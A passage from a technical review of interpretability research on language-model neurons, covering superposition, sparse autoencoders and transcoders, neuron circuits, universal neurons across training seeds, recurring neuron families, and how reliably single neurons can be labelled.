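Here x lists the features' values, and each column of W is one feature's direction. A network with two dimensions, trained on five features that were always present, stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions.

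Elhage and colleagues chose the features themselves, and they say it is very unclear how much of their result carries over to real networks. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that two perpendicular features in two neurons will mix if their directions don't line up with the neuron axes. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) cites a proof that random starting weights can make several features share one neuron even when there are more than enough neurons. The case against neuron families doesn't depend on which explanation is right, because a label for a single neuron is incomplete under all of them.

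### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, one could try to find the directions and classify those. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that researchers train on a model's activations. It has many more units than the vector it reads, and these units are also called features. The activation of feature i is f_i = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i), where e_i is the feature's reading vector, and the autoencoder rebuilds x as a constant plus f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + …, where each d_i is a direction. Training minimises

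‖x − rebuilt x‖² + λ Σ f_i ‖d_i‖

The second term penalises active features, so only a few are active on any one input. In the example above, an ideal autoencoder would learn three features, one for each of A, B and C.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token. One feature responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to images of it. When the researchers fixed this feature at ten times its maximum activation, the model described itself as the bridge.

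They also compared features with neurons. For 82% of the features they sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. In random samples of 50 features and 50 neurons, the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts and were much harder to interpret. The neurons were also less interpretable in automated ratings of 100 random features and 100 random neurons.

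These results support the claim that features are easier to describe than neurons, but they are weaker evidence that the model computes with features. The autoencoders could have left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and Templeton and colleagues acknowledge having no rigorous way to check whether their features capture the model's computation. Shi and colleagues cite a more troubling result, in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests.

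Gurnee and colleagues, who described neuron families, found that only 1–5% of neurons had counterparts in models trained from other seeds. They count this as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for most of what a network does. They still think it is worth looking for neurons that recur across models, because the few they found were often interpretable.

### Circuits made of neurons

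One reply to this view is that the activation function favours the neuron axes because it acts on each neuron separately. Elhage and colleagues describe this as a pressure towards one feature per neuron, and superposition as a pressure in the opposite direction. Experiments are needed to determine which pressure is stronger in a trained language model.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, from January 2026, tests whether a few neurons can account for a behaviour. A set of units that does so is called a circuit. The behaviour here is subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, on four types of sentence. For example, "The secretaries near the cars" should continue with "have", and "The secretary near the cars" with "has". For each type, the researchers followed the same steps:

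1. Using 300 pairs of sentences, score each unit by its contribution to the gap between the logits of the two verb forms.
2. Keep the highest-scoring units and fix all the others at their average activations.
3. On 40 new pairs, measure how much of the gap remains.

The share that remains is the circuit's faithfulness:

faithfulness = (gap with the circuit − gap with every unit fixed) / (full gap − gap with every unit fixed)

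Suppose the full gap is 5, and it drops to 1 when every unit is fixed at its average. A circuit that produces a gap of 4.6 on its own has a faithfulness of (4.6 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 0.9. A second measure, completeness, applies the same formula when the circuit's units are fixed at their averages and everything else is left intact. It should be near zero. If it isn't, the circuit has left out units that can also produce the gap.

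Earlier comparisons often used the coordinates of a feed-forward layer's output instead of its neurons. No activation function acts on those coordinates, and circuits built from them had to be about 100 times larger than circuits built from neurons. This fits the argument about the neuron axes, but it isn't a pure test because a layer of this model also has more neurons (14,336) than output coordinates (4,096).

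The paper then compares neurons with the features of published autoencoders. With integrated gradients, the kind of score that Dai and colleagues used to find knowledge neurons, neuron circuits still had to be somewhat larger than feature circuits. The gap closed with a newer score, RelP, which treats attention weights, normalisation divisors and the nonlinear part of each gate as constants when it traces contributions backwards. With RelP, about 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Neurons were also competitive with features in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models.

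The feature circuits had one advantage in this comparison, because they could include an error term (whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct) as a unit of its own. Nobody can interpret that term, and circuits of neurons don't have one.

A small circuit can still contain neurons that are hard to interpret. In the sentences about secretaries, the important neurons at the subject and the word after it were generally in the middle layers and tracked whether the subject was plural. Those at the last word were in very late layers and tracked the form of the verb. Neuron 17.4140 is easy to understand because it fires on plural nouns in several languages. Neuron 19.12056 has negative activations on English plural subjects such as "they", but its positive activations are less clean and seem to involve Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able to". An automatic description of its negative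 activations mentions "direct references to objects or concepts" but not plurals.

A second experiment asked an instruction-tuned version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found 257 neurons with high scores and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including neurons for Texas and neurons that promote saying a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 similar questions, changing the activation of a single neuron, 23.8079, switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. These results show that some neurons have clear and important roles in the answer, but not that the other 234 do. The paper lists the number of neurons in a full circuit as a limitation.

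### Learned features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many transcoder features line up with neurons. Transcoders resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output from its input, so each feature has a reading vector and a writing vector, like a neuron. The features are learned without reference to neurons, so we would expect them to rarely line up if neurons were arbitrary directions.

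They treated each gated neuron as two units, one for positive and one for negative activations. When the gate is well open, the activation is roughly the product of the gate product g and the input product u, and

g × u = [(g + u)² − (g − u)²] / 4

A large positive activation therefore requires a large g + u, so the positive unit in effect reads the sum of the neuron's gate and input weights, while the negative unit reads their difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski counted a feature as a copy of a neuron if both its vectors had a cosine similarity above about 0.6 with those of a single unit.

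Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 1B, such copies made up only 5.9% of the transcoder's features but 57.9% of feature activations. In Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37.1% and 82.8%. Copies were far less common in early layers. The copies accounted for nearly all the agreement between the transcoder's Jacobian and that of the original layer, so the remaining features did little to capture how the layer responds to small changes in its input.

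The comparison also weakens the argument from universality. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, two transcoders with a million features each, trained from different seeds, had only about 22,000 features in common. By the standard Gurnee and colleagues applied to neurons, learned features are no more universal, even though both transcoders were trained on the same model. About half of the shared features were copies of neurons. In the smallest transcoders, which had about 32,000 features each, 78% of the shared features were copies.

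Neurons did worse than transcoders on some tests. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest neurons in each layer, the model's predictions worsened more than they did with transcoders. Adding a trained linear correction to each layer's output reversed this result, but the correction had been trained partly on that same measure. Transcoders still rebuilt the layers' outputs more accurately. They were also much better at representing particular two-word phrases. For 75.6% of 1,500 phrases, the text that most strongly activated the best-matching transcoder feature contained the phrase, compared with close to 0% for neurons. This failure was not visible in the neurons' score of 0.988 on a standard classification measure.

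### A minority of clean neurons

An intermediate position is that a minority of neurons carry one feature each and the rest carry mixtures. This is possible in theory. Elhage and colleagues' networks developed both kinds of neuron, and *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) analyses toy models in which a feature's importance helps determine how much capacity it gets. The most important features get their own dimensions, while less important ones share dimensions or are left out.

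Measurements on GPT-2 also support this view. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons with counterparts in other models usually have a negative input to the activation function and occasionally a very positive one, as expected of a neuron that detects one rare feature. For other neurons, the input follows a bell curve. This is expected of a neuron that responds to a mixture of features, because many small, unrelated influences add up to a bell curve, but a neuron that tracks a single continuous quantity could look the same.

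On this view, the families in earlier sections are real but cover few neurons. That fits the strict count of token detectors in OPT-66B, about 0.2% of the model's neurons. The objection affects some families less than others. An entropy neuron lengthens the residual stream whatever makes it fire, so it can be polysemantic and still belong to its family. By contrast, a label such as "weather detector" is wrong if the neuron also responds to something else.

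It is hard to separate neurons that have one clear meaning from those that don't. In the Gemma 3 4B layer, 78% to 93% of neurons had at least one transcoder feature that copied them, depending on the transcoder's size, but the copies fired only about a third as often as the neurons. In an automated test, neurons' strongest activations were about as coherent as those of transcoder features, but their broader activations were noticeably less so. Many neurons may therefore have one clear meaning when they fire strongly and a mixture of meanings otherwise.

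Some concepts need more than one neuron. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 and no neuron dedicated to red. Transcoder features that combined two to four neurons isolated the colour. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as preliminary evidence that transcoders can separate meanings that neurons mix.

### What would settle the question

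To decide between these positions, researchers would have to explain the same behaviours in the same model with both kinds of unit, then compare the explanations on size, faithfulness and clarity. Size is the number of units a circuit needs. Faithfulness is how much of the behaviour the circuit reproduces, not counting what uninterpretable error terms contribute. Clarity is how well a judge can use a unit's description to predict its weak and strong activations, without knowing which kind of unit it is. Researchers should also test random directions as a control, because even nearly untrained autoencoders score well.

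| Result at equal faithfulness | Position it supports |
|---|---|
| Features give smaller or clearer circuits for nearly all behaviours | Neurons are the wrong unit |
| Neurons do as well as features for nearly all behaviours | Neurons are a sound unit |
| Neurons do as well only where a few single-feature neurons carry the behaviour | A minority of neurons are worth classifying |

The existing evidence covers parts of this test. On subject-verb agreement, circuits made of neurons and circuits made of autoencoder features are about equal in size and faithfulness, but this is a single grammatical skill, and nobody in the study rated the clarity of both circuits. The results for two-word phrases suggest that neurons would do worse than features on behaviours that depend on rare, specific features. For explanations of whole predictions, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that some transcoders outperformed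 neurons at practical sizes while others didn't, so a fair test would also have to use several dictionaries. On factual knowledge, *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) argues for features, but its experiment mainly shows that sparse autoencoders decompose neuron activations better than other methods such as principal component analysis.

The best unit may be neither the neuron nor the autoencoder feature. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tests how well different units can be used to locate the variables a model uses in a task. Autoencoder features did no better than the ordinary coordinates of hidden vectors, a broader category than feed-forward neurons. Researchers got the best results from directions they had trained for each task, using a hypothesis about which variables the model computes. Those directions don't line up with the coordinates, which supports the view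 that concepts can be spread over many units. But researchers need a hypothesis to find them, so the method can't supply a general catalogue to replace neuron families.

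## Do the same families appear in other models?

Two models might match neuron by neuron, so that the neuron that fires on "weather" in one has a counterpart in the other. Or they might only contain the same kinds of neuron, such as suppression neurons in their last layers, without individual neurons corresponding. This looser match is enough for a general catalogue of neuron types, but applying findings about a particular neuron to a new model requires that neuron to have a counterpart there.

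### Matching neurons across training runs

Gurnee and colleagues looked for matches between individual neurons in five GPT2-medium models (a to e), which had the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. They assumed that changing the seed is the smallest change one can make to a model, so the result would be a rough upper limit on how well neurons could match between less similar models.

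They ran the models on 100 million tokens from the Pile and compared every neuron i in model a with every neuron j in each other model, using the correlation between their activations:

ρ(i, j) = average of (v_i − μ_i)(v_j − μ_j) / (σ_i σ_j)

Here v is a neuron's activation on a token, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that neuron's activations. The correlation is 1 if the two neurons' activations rise and fall exactly together. Storing the activations of two models would have taken 36 petabytes, so the researchers kept running totals instead. For each neuron in model a, they then took the highest correlation with any neuron in the other model.

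With 98,304 candidates, even a neuron without a real counterpart will have a fairly good best match. The researchers therefore needed a baseline, and got one by multiplying the activations of each layer in the other model by a random matrix. This approximately rotates the layer, replacing its neurons with random mixtures that carry much the same information. The excess correlation of neuron i is

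excess(i) = average over models b to e of [ max ρ(i, neuron) − max ρ(i, mixture) ]

If a layer had no tendency to represent concepts in individual neurons, the mixtures would match about as well as the neurons, and the excess would be close to zero. For example, if a neuron's best matches in the four other models have an average correlation of 0.85 and the best mixtures average 0.25, the excess is 0.60. This is above the cut-off of 0.5, so the neuron counts as universal.

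| Model | Layers | Neurons | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium | 24 | 98,304 | 1.23% |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 36,864 | 1.26% |
| GPT2-small | 12 | 36,864 | 4.16% |

In GPT2-medium, 1,253 neurons passed, which is 1.27% of the total and slightly more than the percentage in the paper. A neuron with a good match in one model usually had one in all four. For universal neurons, the best match in the most similar model was on average only 0.105 higher than in the least similar one. The best matches also tended to be at a similar depth.

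GPT2-small has a much higher share of universal neurons than the other two models, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons may become rarer as models grow. Size can't be the only reason, because Pythia-160M has as many layers and neurons as GPT2-small but less than a third of its share of universal neurons. Training differences can't be the only reason either, since GPT2-medium had the same training text and dropout rate as GPT2-small but still has a lower share. Three models are too few to separate the effects of size and training.

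Several neurons in model a can also have the same best match in model b, so these percentages don't count one-to-one pairs. If model a has four neurons that fire on "an" and model b has only one, all four can still pass.

### Rare firing and near-duplicates

Universal neurons typically have larger weights and a more strongly negative bias than other neurons in the same layer. The bias keeps them inactive on most text, but they occasionally fire very strongly. As with entropy neurons, the large weights suggest that they do something useful.

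The measure may favour such neurons, though. A random mixture of thousands of neurons can't easily reproduce rare, sharp bursts of activity, so a neuron that fires this way has a low baseline. A neuron that follows a broad property of the text, such as its formality, might match its counterpart at 0.90, but if many neurons in the layer also reflect that property, the best mixture could reach 0.45. The neuron would then fail with an excess of 0.45. The share of universal neurons is therefore a better estimate of how many sharply tuned neurons recur than of how many neurons recur in total.

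Many universal neurons have near-duplicates in their own model. Gurnee and colleagues found 105 neurons that fire on the marker that opens every text, and they were surprised that a model would use several neurons where one with larger output weights could do the same job. They offer five possible explanations:

- Weight decay makes it cheaper to spread a computation over several neurons.
- Dropout encourages redundancy.
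- Some duplicates were useful earlier in training and are now left over.
- The duplicates share a common feature but also respond to different rare ones.
- Each duplicate makes its own errors, and the model averages them out.

The first explanation is weaker than it sounds. Weight decay penalises the squared lengths of the input and output weights. Two identical neurons whose input and output weights all have length 1 incur a total penalty of 4. A single ReLU neuron can produce the same combined output if its input and output weights each have length √2, and its penalty is also 4. Using two neurons therefore doesn't reduce the penalty with ReLU, and probably reduces it only a little with GELU when the neurons fire strongly. The researchers also have doubts about dropout, because in these models it acted on the output of the whole layer and not on individual neurons.

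They favour the last two explanations because very few neurons are duplicates in both weights and behaviour. One could choose between these two by looking at the tokens on which near-duplicates disagree. If the disagreements form coherent topics, the neurons respond to different rare features. If they look random, averaging is more likely.

### Universal neurons during training

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on five GPT-2 Small models at three points in training. They used 5 million tokens and compared model a with one other model at a time, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with those above.

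| Training completed | Universal with a cut-off of 0.4 | With 0.5 | With 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| Half | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| Three quarters | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

The share depends heavily on the cut-off, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it. The trend is the same at all three cut-offs. With the 0.5 cut-off, the share a quarter of the way through training was already 83% of its value at the three-quarter mark. Nandan and colleagues conclude that universal neurons emerge early, but they have no earlier checkpoint, so the experiment can't show when most of them appeared.

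More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The share was above 90% in the last two layers and lowest in layers 2 to 5. This measure compares a neuron with neurons in another model at the same checkpoint, not with its own earlier behaviour. A neuron could therefore count as persistent even if it had switched to detecting something else that the other model also detects. That is probably rare, but correlating each neuron with its own earlier behaviour would rule it out.

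Zeroing all the universal neurons raised the loss and substantially changed the models' predictions. Those in the first layer had by far the largest effect. This fits Gurnee and colleagues' suggestion that unigram neurons, which are mostly in the first two layers, extend the token embeddings. If they do, every later layer would depend on these neurons.

Nandan and colleagues also report that ablating all the non-universal neurons produced minimal change, which is harder to accept. Taken literally, this means that removing about 94% of the neurons in the model's feed-forward layers had little effect. That would be extraordinary, especially since non-universal neurons tend to be active more often. The researchers may have ablated a smaller control group, but the paper doesn't describe one. A fair control would match the universal neurons in number, layer and weight size, because neurons with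 large weights generally have larger effects whether or not they are universal.

### Families whose members don't match

A family of neurons can recur across models even if its individual neurons aren't universal, so recurring families may include more than the 1% to 5% of neurons that are universal. In GPT2-small, GPT2-medium and Pythia-160M, Gurnee and colleagues found that among neurons that fire very often, almost all have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions. These neurons are mostly in the first quarter of each network. Their excess correlation is low, so they aren't universal by this measure, but the group appears in the same place in all three models.

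The table compares the evidence for families defined by what a neuron reads, what it writes or how the two are related.

| Family | Found in | Method | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token detectors | OPT, GPT-2 | on/off test by Voita and colleagues; variance score by Gurnee and colleagues | neurons in OPT-350M don't respond to small sets of tokens; no known count in gated models |
| Positional neurons | OPT, GPT-2 | mutual information with position, in both studies | larger OPT models lack the oscillatory kind |
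| Prediction and suppression neurons | GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama, Qwen, OLMo, looped models | shape of the vocabulary projection, in work by Gurnee and colleagues, Lad and colleagues, Gerstner and Schütze and Blayney and colleagues | skew alone can't separate the two in gated models |
| Entropy neurons | GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma, Llama 2, OLMo | null-space and frozen-divisor tests by Stolfo and colleagues; null-space test only in OLMo | weaker effect through normalisation in Pythia and Gemma |
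| Token frequency neurons | GPT-2, Pythia | ablation with the frequency direction restored, by Stolfo and colleagues | no results for gated models |
| Attention deactivation neurons | GPT-2, OLMo | comparison of output weights with attention weights; ablation only in GPT-2 | OLMo-7B has none that switch heads on |
| Early enrichment, late depletion | Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Qwen, Mistral, Yi | weight cosines by Gerstner and Schütze | the reverse in GPT-2 and Pythia-160M |

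Prediction and suppression neurons have been found in the widest range of models. Lad and colleagues found that prediction neurons come before suppression neurons in both GPT-2, which runs each attention layer before its feed-forward layer, and Pythia, which runs the two in parallel. This order therefore doesn't depend on that design choice.

The evidence for entropy neurons covers fewer models but is more uniform. Stolfo and colleagues treated about the lowest 1% of the unembedding's directions as the null space in all seven models, and confirmed the mechanism by ablation. They don't know why normalisation explains less of the neurons' effect in Pythia and Gemma, but suspect differences in architecture and training settings.

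The OLMo-7B results show how easily a family can seem to recur because of the way researchers set the test. Gerstner and Schütze had to adapt the GPT-2 definitions, which don't come with fixed cut-offs:

| Family | Cut-off in OLMo-7B | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | kurtosis at least 231 above that of a normal distribution | 1,319 |
| Suppression | the same | 410 |
| Partition | variance high enough to leave exactly 1,000 neurons | 1,000 |
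| Entropy | an especially large share of the output in the null space | 2 |
| Attention deactivation | cosine above 0.71 in absolute value, excluding neurons already counted above | 4 |

The figure for partition neurons doesn't show whether OLMo has such a family, because the same rule would find 1,000 in any model with that many neurons. The split between prediction and suppression neurons depends on guessing the usual sign of each neuron's activation from its weights, a guess that Gerstner and Schütze call not very trustworthy. The locations of these neurons are better evidence, because they are mostly in OLMo's final layers, as in GPT-2, and the researchers didn't use depth to select them.

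### Early or late suppression

The models differ most clearly in where neurons suppress the features they detect. In OPT, the token detectors that lower the scores of their own triggers are in the first half of the network. In GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, the neurons whose input and output weights are most opposed are in the first quarter. The order is reversed in the 12 gated models, where neurons that strengthen the features they detect (enrichment) come early and neurons that weaken them (depletion) come late. Gerstner and Schütze conclude that gated models have a quite different internal structure.

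Some gated models are exceptions. In Yi-6B, 68% of the neurons in the first layer are conditional enrichment neurons. The share falls to almost zero in the next layers, then rises to around 25% in layers 11 to 17 of 32. In OLMo-1B, 17% of the neurons in layer 9 of 16 are conditional depletion neurons, so depletion isn't confined to the end of the network.

A difference in measurement could explain the conflict with OPT. Voita and colleagues examined only token detectors, and a detector can lower the score of its trigger token without counting as a depletion neuron. For example, neuron 29.4101 in OLMo-7B activates on "YouTube", lowers the score of "YouTube" and promotes words such as "views" and "channels". It behaves like one of OPT's detectors, but its cosines place it in the orthogonal output class. Llama or OLMo could therefore have thousands of early detectors that lower the scores of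 their triggers but aren't counted as depletion neurons.

The few early neurons that Gerstner and Schütze describe in OLMo don't look like that, however. One in layer 4 activates on "Egypt" and another on "Ireland". Each neuron has its country's name among the top tokens for all three of its weight vectors. Both are conditional enrichment neurons, so they seem to strengthen their triggers. Gerstner and Schütze didn't choose these examples systematically, and a proper count could give a different result.

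Measurement is unlikely to explain the conflict with GPT-2 and Pythia, because Gurnee and colleagues computed the same cosine between input and output weights, so something about the models must differ. Dropout and GPT-2's position vectors are unlikely causes, since Pythia-160M had neither and shows the same early opposition. Size is also unlikely, because Qwen2.5-0.5B is only slightly larger than GPT2-medium and follows the gated pattern. Gating is the most obvious remaining candidate, but gated models also tend to be newer and trained on more text, and some have no biases.

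Even if gating moves the depletion neurons, the feed-forward layers may still have much the same effect. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that closed gates shrink what these layers read in most gated models, and that active neurons with opposed weights do so in GPT-2 and Pythia-160M.

Suppose an ordinary GELU neuron reads "rain", has a bias of 2 and writes −0.25 units of rain for each unit of activation. Its activation is 1.95 when there is no rain in the stream and 3.00 when there is one unit, so that unit makes it remove another 0.26 units. A gated enrichment neuron that reads and writes "rain", with its gate closed at the lowest point of Swish, removes 0.28 units for one unit of rain. The cosines of these two neurons have opposite signs, but both neurons shrink the rain component by about a quarter.

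This could explain why the early depletion neurons in GPT-2 fire so often. A neuron that is nearly always on can shrink a direction on almost every token, and a gated model may not need such neurons if its closed gates already have that effect. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it doesn't apply to OPT's token detectors, which fire rarely and target particular words.

The evidence favours a real difference in architecture for GPT-2 and Pythia, though what the layers do probably differs less than the weights suggest. For OPT, the question is open until someone runs the trigger test on a gated model.

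### What would settle it

To isolate the effect of gating, researchers could train pairs of models with the same size, training text and seeds, where only one model in each pair has gated neurons. Shazeer's comparison of GELU and GeGLU layers already used such a design, though to measure performance. At every depth, researchers would need to measure the cosine between input and output weights, the share of token detectors that lower their triggers, and how much the layer shrinks its input on ordinary text. In early layers, the token-detector measurement should use the input embeddings as well as the unembedding, because Gerstner and Schütze often used input embeddings to interpret early OLMo neurons.

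Gating would be the cause if only the ungated models developed early depletion neurons. If the gated models developed them too, the cause would have to be something else that changed between model generations. If the cosines differed but the layers shrank their input equally, different neurons would be producing the same effect in the two kinds of model.

It is also unclear whether individual neurons recur in large models. The largest model in the seed experiments has only a few hundred million parameters, because training a large model several times is expensive. More seeds do exist. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) cites PolyPythias, a project with fifty pre-training runs. Comparing the neurons also takes a lot of computation. Two copies of GPT2-medium have almost 10 billion pairs of neurons, and two copies of OPT-66B would have nearly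 6 trillion. Gurnee and colleagues suggest comparing only nearby layers, since the best matches are usually at similar depths. For GPT2-medium, comparing each layer with three layers in the other copy instead of all 24 would cut the work to an eighth.

None of these comparisons includes current frontier models. The newest conventional models in the table of families date from 2024, and outside researchers can't compute cosines or vocabulary projections for models whose weights are private. Developers could run the same tests and publish the counts without releasing the weights.

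Model families are harder to compare when they use different tokenisers. If one tokeniser keeps "weather" as a single token and another splits it in two, a neuron in the first model has one activation for the word and a neuron in the second has two, so their activations can't be correlated directly. Researchers could instead compare activations at the ends of words, where both models have processed the same text, but this would miss neurons that respond to word fragments.

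Vocabulary size also affects the test for prediction neurons. Suppose a neuron raises the logits of ten tokens equally and doesn't change the rest. Its kurtosis is about 5,000 with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, but about 25,000 with a vocabulary of 250,000. Real projections are noisier, but a fixed cut-off could still count more neurons as prediction neurons in one model just because its tokeniser has more tokens. Testing every model on a shared set of whole words would remove most of this difference.

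A convincing test of whether a family recurs would fix its definition and cut-offs on one model, then apply them unchanged to others. It would also compare each count with random vectors and use ablation to confirm that the neurons have the expected effect. A family that passed at similar relative depths in several architectures would be a common feature of language models. If researchers had to adjust the cut-offs for each model to find any members, the family would mostly reflect the choice of cut-offs. Running the correlation experiment on the same models would show whether individual neurons in a family also match across models. The share of universal neurons could fall towards zero in larger models even if the families remained.

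## Can one neuron be given one role?

Even if a family of neurons recurs in every model, its label may describe only part of what each member does. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, are a familiar example. But a neuron that acts on a single word may not fit a single label either, because it may promote the word in some contexts and suppress it in others. Some labels fail because they are based on examples from too narrow a range of text. Others accurately describe when a neuron fires, but the neuron hardly affects the model's predictions.

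### Three neurons in OLMo-7B

Gerstner and Schütze examined one OLMo-7B neuron from each of their six weight-based classes. They considered only neurons with a strong effect on a few tokens, and for most classes they chose the one whose vocabulary projection had the highest kurtosis. All six are in the last four layers. They then searched 20 million tokens of OLMo's training text for the passages that activated each neuron most strongly in either direction.

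Neuron 28.4737, from the enrichment class, is the simplest case. Its gate, input and output weights all point roughly towards "review". When the residual stream already contains evidence that "review" comes next, the neuron strengthens that prediction. Its strongest activation, 13.75, is on the line break after an e-book description, where "Reviews" follows. Its strongest negative activation is only −2.25, so one label covers nearly everything important that the neuron does.

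Neuron 31.9634 is a depletion neuron that acts on the word "again". Its input weights point towards "again", while its gate and output weights point away from it. A positive activation therefore lowers the score of "again", and a negative activation raises it.

| Gate product | Input product | Effect on "again" | Where this happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | lowers it (activation up to 5.12) | often on punctuation, before "meanwhile" or "instead" |
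| positive | negative | raises it (activation down to −3.48) | text with no obvious link to "again" |
| slightly negative | positive | raises it a little | where "again" would fit, such as on "once" |

In the first case, the stream contains evidence for and against "again". Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the neuron keeps "again" from competing with similar words that fit better. In the second, the stream points away from "again", apparently by accident, and the neuron pushes it back toward "again". Such accidents are likely if the model stores concepts in superposition. In the third, the small negative output of a closed gate reverses the neuron's usual action, so the "depletion" neuron strengthens the word it reads.

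Neuron 30.10972, a proportional change neuron, acts on the token "when". Its gate opens if the residual stream points away from "when". If the stream also contains time-related words, the activation is negative and the neuron promotes "when". Otherwise, the activation is positive and the neuron suppresses "when" further. This neuron, too, can either promote or suppress its token, but the condition that determines which is easy to state.

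The classification schemes disagree about two of the three neurons:

| Basis of the label | 28.4737 | 31.9634 | 30.10972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest examples | text before "review" | punctuation before "meanwhile" or "instead" | "at", where "at once" would fit |
| Skew of the vocabulary projection | prediction | suppression | suppression |
| Skew, with a guess at the activation's usual sign | prediction | prediction | prediction |
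| Weight cosines | enrichment | depletion | proportional change |
| Effect at the strongest activation | raises "review" | lowers "again" | raises "when" |

None of the three would count as a token detector, because each depends on context. Without ablations, nobody can say whether any task depends on them.

The second skew test predicts the usual sign of a neuron's activation from the cosine between its gate and input weights. Going by the neurons' strongest activations, this prediction corrects the label for the "when" neuron but makes the label for the "again" neuron wrong. The "again" neuron's gate and input weights point in roughly opposite directions (their cosine is −0.72), so we would expect mostly negative activations, but it often activates positively.

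The same test gives an odd result for depletion neurons in general. Of the 243 whose gate and input weights are clearly aligned or opposed, it classifies 73 as prediction neurons and none as suppression neurons. Under the test's rule, the gates of all 73 must point away from the words they act on, as in the "again" neuron. None has a gate that detects a word and output weights that remove it, although the name "depletion" suggests this combination.

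Two of the weight-based labels also depend on the 0.5 cut-off. A slightly higher cut-off would make the "review" neuron a conditional enrichment neuron, and a cut-off of 0.4 would make the "when" neuron a depletion neuron.

These neurons are favourable cases, and Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge that readers could accuse them of cherry-picking. They looked at other neurons more briefly and found less clear-cut cases. The weights of neuron 30.3143 relate to officials and unproven allegations, but it fires on "Philippines", and they couldn't explain why. Neuron 30.5372 promotes "natural" and suppresses words like "institute" when its activation is positive. On "Massachusetts" it does the opposite and promotes "Institute", probably because of MIT.

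### Examples from one kind of text

The strongest examples for the "when" neuron come from unusual text, such as a web page that reads "at as soon as" where a person would write "at once". Gerstner and Schütze suspect that software paraphrased the page by replacing "once" with a synonym, and that OLMo's training data also included versions with "at when". Top examples drawn from a collection without such pages might lead researchers to label the neuron differently.

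Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that the examples that activate a neuron most can be badly misleading. They ran BERT on about 625,000 sentences from four collections and looked at the ten sentences from each collection that most activated a given neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about what a song meant. Those from one set of Wikipedia passages began with a date, and those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each list looked coherent, but no two suggested the same concept.

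Annotators then judged lists of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had picked them. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons, compared with 14% of lists of random sentences. But they also found one in 82% of the lists for random directions. Across the four collections, neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's vectors. Sentences from each collection occupy their own region, and sentences that are close together tend to be about similar things. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often close together and share a topic, even if the direction has no meaning of its own. The annotators also varied widely in how many patterns they reported, with one averaging 1.6 per list and another 0.56.

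The "neurons" in this study were coordinates of the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a marker at the start of each sentence, not hidden units of a feed-forward layer. Nothing makes these coordinates special compared with other directions. The study shows that a coherent list of top examples is weak evidence for a label, since random directions produce such lists just as easily. Because it didn't examine feed-forward neurons, it doesn't show that they change their meaning from one text collection to another.

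Some patterns did hold across collections. The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from group to group. Within one collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with the 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four collections, but that is still much more than chance would produce.

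*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons promoting one particular next token are less vulnerable to the illusion, because they should promote it in any context. The top prompts in its experiments came from at least two parts of the Pile, which makes a consistent pattern more convincing. The paper acknowledges that such a neuron might still activate most strongly in only one kind of text.

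### Testing written explanations

A written explanation of a neuron can be tested on text that its author never saw. In 2023, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to write explanations for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored each explanation by having GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activations, then correlating the predictions with the real ones. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) assessed 300 explanations that had scored at least 0.8, which only 0.6% of the neurons reached.

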